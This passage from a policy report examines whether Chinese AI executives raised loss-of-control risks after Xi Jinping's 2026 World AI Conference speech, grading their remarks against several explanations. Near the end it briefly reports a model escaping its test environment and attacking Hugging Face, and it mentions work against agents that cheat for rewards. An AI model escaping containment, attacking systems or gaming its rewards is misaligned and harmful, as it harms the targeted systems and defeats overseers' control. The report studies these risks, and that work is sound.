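If company heads had started warning about loss of control a few months after a leader did, the timing would fit the idea that the leader's remarks gave them permission to speak, but better models could also have worried both the leader and the executives. Lu wrote that Chinese decision-makers treated the safety of general-purpose models as a distant concern while China's models lagged, and became more proactive as those models approached the frontier. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, likewise found that Chinese policy moves in cycles with the country's view of its technical standing and its economy.

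Foreign debate may also be a shared cause. ChatGPT made AI safety a prominent subject in China in early 2023. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that warnings by researchers at Anthropic drew attention to it there again in September 2026. An executive could have become worried after reading either debate, without any encouragement from Beijing.

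Experts may also influence officials. Sheehan traces the idea of human control from scientists to the state. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper warning that the default result of a self-improving AGI would be "catastrophic" without enough countermeasures. That September a science ministry committee called for AI to remain under human control, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative adopted similar language in October 2023. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) also traces CnAISDA to a small group of concerned scientists in the late 2010s. Executives may therefore have already heard an idea discussed by the time it appears in official language.

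The permission explanation is also hard to test because there were so many official signals, including Xi's 2023 initiative, the Shanghai Declaration and the premier's 2025 speech. The Central Committee's July 2024 meeting called for AI safety oversight, which was arguably more important than the Declaration, issued the same month. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI described documents from such meetings as among the most authoritative guides to the leadership's thinking (Ng (2024), in *AI Policy in China*). Almost any bold remark therefore follows a signal by a few months, and a defender of the explanation can always say that an earlier signal was too weak.

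Mueller and colleagues tested cause and effect using natural experiments, events that affect some firms and not others much as a deliberate experiment would. They found that firms sounded more like the state after regulators inspected them. WAIC offers no such comparison, because every executive there could hear the same premier. Comparing what the same person says in different places, or checking whether executives adopt a leader's unusual wording, is more informative.

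### What should happen if the top leader names loss of control?

Xi said at WAIC in July 2026 that China must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control", in a translation quoted by MIRI. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute called it his first known mention of loss-of-control risks specific to AI. Nobody in China could give a stronger signal, and "loss of control" is much less ambiguous than "controllable".

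| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | More company heads soon describe loss of control at WAIC, some in Xi's own terms | Full speeches show no increase |
| Caution | Company heads repeat Xi's phrase but add no examples from their own work | They describe their own models' dangerous behaviour in front of leaders |
| Programme | Only executives invited to safety sessions say more | Executives raise the danger in industrial sessions, or avoid it in safety sessions |
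| Commerce | Little changes, except at companies that sell security or would benefit from stricter rules | Founders seeking customers or investors volunteer warnings about their own products |
| Belief | Warnings increase when models show new dangers, whoever has spoken | Warnings increase immediately without new technical evidence |

Permission and caution could both lead an executive to say that AI must stay under human control, "as President Xi has said". That remark would score a 1 and give little evidence for either explanation. Over time, executives who feel permitted to discuss risk should add detail about what might go wrong, while cautious ones should stay close to Xi's wording. It would be useful to look for his distinction between "inherent and secondary" risks, which Arcesati and Lu both singled out, because it is much less common than the phrase "safe and controllable".

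Even this test is imperfect. Moonshot AI announced its powerful Kimi K3 model during the same conference, so an executive who sounded more worried afterwards might have been reacting to Xi's speech or to the new model. By mid-September, the American debate and the Foreign Ministry's attack on it were further influences. The most useful evidence should therefore come from the conference and the seven or eight weeks after it, although some executives had probably finished their conference speeches before they heard Xi's.

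## Did executives speak more boldly in 2026, after Xi Jinping named loss of control?

Reports from the conference of 17–20 July 2026 quote 27 Chinese executives, and none of them is on record describing a severe risk or repeating Xi Jinping's warning about a loss of control over AI. Xi had opened the conference in person and called for measures against such a loss, in front of the leaders of Kazakhstan, Cambodia and Thailand and the UN secretary-general. If a leader's words give company heads permission to speak, the executives' remarks should have been their boldest yet.

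### Xi's keynote

Near the start of the official English text, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), Xi asks, "How to get along with thinking machines?" He then makes four points, about openness, risk, cultural diversity and global governance. On risk, he calls for AI to be "a trusted tool for humanity" and wants countries to take its "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. He proposes laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control". He ends the passage by complaining that some countries overstretch the idea of national security, which is how China usually describes American technology restrictions.

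The words "loss of control" come near the end. In the English version, AI is advancing at "a staggering speed", so people must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The Chinese sentence, printed beside the English in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), links the speed of AI more closely to the need for safeguards. Roughly translated, the faster the technology advances, the more promptly people must improve their measures against 失控 (loss of control). This is close to Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law, under which safety should rise in step with capability.

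Xi's speech scores a 4, the top of the risk scale, because he named loss of control as a danger. It is the least detailed 4 in any of the four years, since he didn't explain how people might lose control. Premier Li Qiang scored only a 1 in 2025 because he said that humanity should control AI but didn't name the danger of losing control. An executive in 2026 could have scored a 4 by quoting one sentence from Xi.

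Rebecca Arcesati called Xi's WAIC remark his first known reference to loss of control over AI in particular, but she adds in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that he had raised the same danger about future technologies in general at a Politburo study session in January. Xiaomeng Lu notes that he also spoke about AI safety at a national science conference a few days before WAIC. Company heads who follow such meetings closely may have expected him to raise the subject.

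### What was he worried about?

Analysts mostly agreed that the language was new, but disagreed about why Xi used it. He may have been worried about misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals its makers did not intend. MIRI, which campaigns on that danger, presented the speech as a warning that AI could escape human control. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo called the reference to safety "groundbreaking" and quoted a leading safety researcher who joked that Xi's comments "could have been written by me".

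Xi's phrase "inherent and secondary risks" is important but ambiguous. Arcesati thought "inherent" might refer to flaws in the design of models, but found it unclear whether China's leaders shared the safety community's worry about alignment. The conference's closing document, Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026), has a passage on AI agents that calls for better "endogenous security capacity" and for action on risks "derived from their application". If Xi was making the same distinction, inherent risks come from the system itself and secondary ones from how people use it. Inherent risks would then include both misaligned models and ordinary software faults.

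Others saw a concern with political control. Arcesati pointed to an essay in the Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, that seemed to widen "human control" to cover human judgment and power in general. Alvin Wang Graylin, who attended the conference, reported that people close to Chinese regulators still understood safety as security and control of information. HRIC, a human rights group that monitors China, argues that political requirements increasingly shape how Chinese AI systems are designed (HRIC, 2026). On this reading, Xi's sentence was mainly meant to announce tighter rules. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China expected more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies may publish. Her firm's newsletter *Regulating open source* (2026) summed up his message as putting stability ahead of near-term gains.

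The speech was also diplomacy, as Lu's point about credible global leadership suggests. An analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, who writes the newsletter *AI Under Heaven*, called the conference a "shopfront" for China's products and ideas on governance. The Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026) offers the same interpretation in its title.

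Xi probably had more than one of these motives, but they pose different risks for a company head. An executive could agree with Xi and describe the company's research if Xi was worried about misaligned AI, but doing so would invite regulation of the company if he was preparing new rules.

### A new organisation and a request to companies

Diplomacy took up much of the official programme. On 16 July, the day before the opening, 29 countries signed the agreement that founded the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which the premier had proposed in 2025. Graylin's list of reported founding members includes Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Brazil and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. WAICO's main purpose is to help developing countries build and use AI.

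Opinions differ on whom WAICO is meant to rival. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said in *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) that it could be China's answer to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. Graylin thought it was intended to compete with the United Nations' work on AI governance but might complement it in practice, since both concentrate on training and access to computing power. At the first UN dialogue on AI governance, held in Geneva ten days earlier, most non-governmental groups had ranked safety first, while governments gave priority to building capacity. WAICO also gives priority to building capacity, so it gave executives a new official reason to talk more about exports and training than about danger.

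The chair's statement is more demanding. It calls on "global leading AI enterprises" to do research and development "with prudence", fit large language models with guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. It warns that such models may threaten power, finance, telecommunications and transport systems. It also restores the 2024 Declaration's language on terrorists and organised criminals, which the 2025 Action Plan left out. The statement scores a 3 because it describes a threat to essential services, and it is the first of the conference's official texts to score above a 2.

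The statement called for restraint from companies more plainly than any earlier text. But "leading" enterprises could mean mainly American ones, and executives who spoke on the opening day may not have seen the statement yet.

### Twenty-seven executives

The broadest collection of remarks is Peng, Ning and colleagues' *Global Business Leaders Share Views on the Future of China's AI Sector* (2026), a round-up that the Shanghai business news service Yicai published the day after Xi spoke. It covers three executives of foreign companies, 23 named Chinese executives, and an unsigned statement from Zhipu. Other reports add four Chinese executives:

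- Xu Li of SenseTime, who commented on the keynote in Ma and Zhang (2026), *China sends fresh signal on global AI cooperation at WAIC*
- Shen Yichen of the optical computing company Lightelligence and Zha Hao of the chip services company Smart Logic, both at the main forum, in China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026)
- Xiong Yinjiang of Light-standard, in Shanghai government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026)

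Two of these 27 people score a 1, none scores a 2, 3 or 4, and the other 25 are marked "none reported". The table shows the eight remarks that came closest to the subject.

| Executive | Closest remark | What decides the grade | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tony Li, Keenon Robotics | Wants a safety assessment framework for humanoid robots | Names no accident or victim | 1 |
| Zhen Lixin, Intsig | Wants an "open, fair, and secure" AI ecosystem | General assurance about data rules | 1 |
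| Sun Changxun, Cloopen | Wants AI companies to write governance rules together | Mentions no danger | None reported |
| Chen Lucheng, CosmoPlat | Promises a full role in global AI governance | Mentions no danger | None reported |
| Yang Zaifei, Haizhi | Wants the capability "to master and steer" language models | Concerns industrial strategy | None reported |
| Jiang Xu, Light Robotics | Wants models to surpass people's physical abilities | Presents it as a goal | None reported |
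| Chris Lai, Metis TechBio | AI could help humanity "rewrite the instructions of life" | Mentions only cures | None reported |
| Xu Li, SenseTime | Praises Xi's remarks on openness and solidarity | Leaves out Xi's remarks on risk | None reported |

Tony Li made the most substantial proposal. A humanoid robot that falls on a customer or grips too hard can injure someone, so a shared safety test would be useful, and he wanted WAICO to provide the setting for it. No other executive in the coverage used a new official institution to argue for safety. He also wanted China to use its early lead in robots to take a leading role in setting global standards, which would help a company that already sells robots.

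Yang Zaifei was urging the industry to stop chasing ever larger models and to connect basic research with industrial use, so by "master and steer" he almost certainly meant that China should become skilled at using the technology. The phrase could also describe human control of a powerful system, which shows why the scale gives ambiguous language the lower reading.

Chris Lai's work was the closest to a severe risk, because AI that can redesign living things for medicine could also help someone design a pathogen. The Shanghai AI Lab had included biological misuse in its list of severe risks a year earlier. Yicai reported only Lai's hopes for treating cancer, immune disorders and brain diseases.

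Xu Li's comment is the most revealing because he was responding directly to the keynote. He quoted Xi's phrases about "openness and win-win cooperation" and "solidarity", said they had inspired him, and looked forward to taking SenseTime's products to more countries. Those phrases come from Xi's first and fourth points, not the second, which was about risk. Xu may have said more than Global Times, a state newspaper, chose to print, but the same article reported Xi's demand for human control, so the newspaper can't have been avoiding the subject.

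Yicai's reporters wrote that business leaders "often" raised safety and governance at the conference. Most of the reporters' examples are about governance, meaning standards, open software and market access. The only detailed example about safety is Tony Li's.

The highest grade for a Chinese executive was thus lower in 2026 than in each previous year, when it was 2. This is weak evidence of a decline, because most of these people got only a sentence or two, whereas Xu Li and Yan Junjie gave full speeches in 2025. The sample is also small, with 27 executives, while the Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts 1,568 experts at the conference. Eight of the 27 work on robots or automated vehicles, where runaway intelligence is a more distant worry than mechanical failure.

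### The companies with the most powerful models

Moonshot AI had the best opportunity to discuss severe risk. It released Kimi K3 to coincide with the conference and said the model's 2.8 trillion parameters would make it the world's largest open-source model. Nobody can withdraw a model once people have downloaded it, so the release raised an obvious safety question, but no comment on that question by a Moonshot executive has turned up. Samm Sacks found the company's booth fairly bare, with free use of its models for visitors who followed it on social media.

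Zhipu's statement in the Yicai round-up is closer to an answer. The company said that "true security stems from openness rather than isolation" and called its approach trustworthy. The statement would score a 1 if a named executive had made it. Zhipu was also defending its business, because Reuters and the Financial Times had reported that month that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's best models.

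Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* reports that Huawei exhibited its new Atlas 950 computing system and that Alibaba and Tencent showed AI agents for offices. We found no remarks about risk at the conference by executives of Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, StepFun or MiniMax, but coverage of these companies is too thin to conclude that their executives said nothing about it.

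A fuller record is available for MiniMax from shortly before the conference. Its vice-president, Xue (2026), spoke at the Shanghai Forum, an academic event at Fudan University, which published a text based on the recording ten days before Xi's keynote. Xue compared the arrival of AI agents to a tsunami that many people on the shore had not noticed, and said this was why the company was "very very excited".

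Xue then explained how MiniMax expected progress to speed up. A model that can innovate would help develop a better successor, which would make the developers more productive, and the cycle would repeat. He called this a "self-recursive effect" and said that AI for writing code had passed the necessary threshold at the end of 2025. He expected other kinds of office work to follow within one to two years.

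A year earlier, Yan Junjie had described MiniMax's models as helpers in building better ones. Xue described a loop that had already begun to accelerate, which is closer to the process Zheng Nanning had warned could escape human control. Xue did say that MiniMax's mission was not to become "a super-intelligent machine". But the text contains no warning and no limit on what the models may do in their own development, so the talk scores 0.

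Developers seem to have been somewhat franker in private. Several people told Graylin that American chip restrictions made safety worse, because labs short of computing power were more likely to test less thoroughly. Anyone who wants more chips has a reason to make this argument, but making it also means admitting that Chinese companies might be skimping on safety, which no executive did in the published coverage.

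Graylin concluded that Chinese laboratories treated safety as obeying the rules, and that loss of control was "largely absent" from their priorities. Triolo, in the same collection, saw a major change in Chinese thinking since 2025, but the two were mostly describing different people. Triolo concentrated on institutes such as the Shanghai AI Lab, where Zhou Bowen now wanted engineers to test models and agents throughout their development. Fudan researchers also released a report on the risks of superintelligence at the conference, according to CGAIG's *"Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI" Officially Released* (2026). Triolo also saw staff from major developers at technical workshops and policy discussions, but he named no company head among them.

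### From the conference to December

Official warnings continued after Xi left Shanghai. Concordia AI reported in the titles of its September briefings that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and biological risks, and that the standards committee had produced a third version of its safety framework. Executives who wanted official backing to discuss AI risk now had more than Xi's one sentence to rely on.

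The clearest invitation for Chinese executives to respond came from abroad on 12 September, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that leading laboratories "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. Elon Musk agreed within hours, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would take similar steps. Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" and supported continued limits on chip exports to China. The head of a Chinese company could hardly endorse the proposal without seeming to accept his position on China.

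Global Times replied with a long article based on interviews with technology analysts from universities and research institutes. Liu Dian of Fudan University argued that mandatory tests and audits would slow smaller competitors more than the leaders, who could afford them. This objection has some merit, since a fixed cost is a greater burden for a small firm. But the tests may still be needed, and a government could exempt weaker models or pay for the testing itself.

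Eric Xu of Huawei is the only Chinese company head with a reply on record. He suggested that Chinese developers should speed up until they could perceive the same risks as the Americans. His reply scores a 1 because he wanted those risks managed but named none of them. No Chinese executive is known to have described severe misuse or loss of control in their own words between July and early December 2026.

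Companies did act on AI risk, however. Concordia AI's briefings from September and October covered a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3, a new safety department at ByteDance, DeepSeek's work against agents that cheat to earn rewards in training, and limits on cyber offence in Moonshot's Kimi. These are not remarks, so they are not graded here, but they show that several companies whose heads said little about danger had staff working on it.

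### Which predictions came true?

No company head is on record describing loss of control in the four and a half months after Xi's speech, which counts against the permission explanation. Full speeches could overturn this result, because the only available evidence from the conference is short quotations. Tony Li's proposal fits a much weaker version, in which official attention makes it easier to suggest a safety standard.

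If executives were being cautious, they should at least have repeated Xi's phrase about control, but they didn't. Xu Li's praise shows that an executive could echo Xi at length and still choose which of his points to repeat.

Executives may also have avoided talking about risk for fear of export limits. Beijing was considering restrictions on the export of advanced models, and a founder who called an open model dangerous would have given officials an argument for restricting it. That could have been costly, since Graylin found that Chinese laboratories increasingly depended on foreign customers, and Xue said that most of MiniMax's revenue came from abroad.

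That concern is as much commercial as political, and the commercial explanation fits the record best. It predicted little change except among companies that would gain from stricter rules. Both executives who scored a 1 worked for companies with something to gain. Keenon would benefit from robot standards that favour early producers, and Intsig from a reputation for handling data lawfully in foreign markets. Companies also had a lot to sell at the conference, where buyers expressed interest in about 20.36 billion yuan of purchases, a quarter more than in 2025.

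The programme explanation is hard to judge because no report quotes a company head at a safety session. It doesn't easily explain the Yicai round-up, though. The reporters wanted views on the direction of China's AI sector, so concerns about that direction would have been relevant.

Executives probably stayed silent partly because they didn't expect to lose control of AI. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories generally thought of AGI as a system "smart enough to do human work", and someone who thinks of it that way may see little reason to fear a takeover. But if disbelief kept executives quiet, they should have given more warnings once models showed new dangers, and by August there was new evidence. An OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, whose defenders used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 after an American model refused to help. Concordia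 AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Chinese developers apparently thought such dangers were relevant to their own products, since they restricted Kimi's use in cyberattacks.
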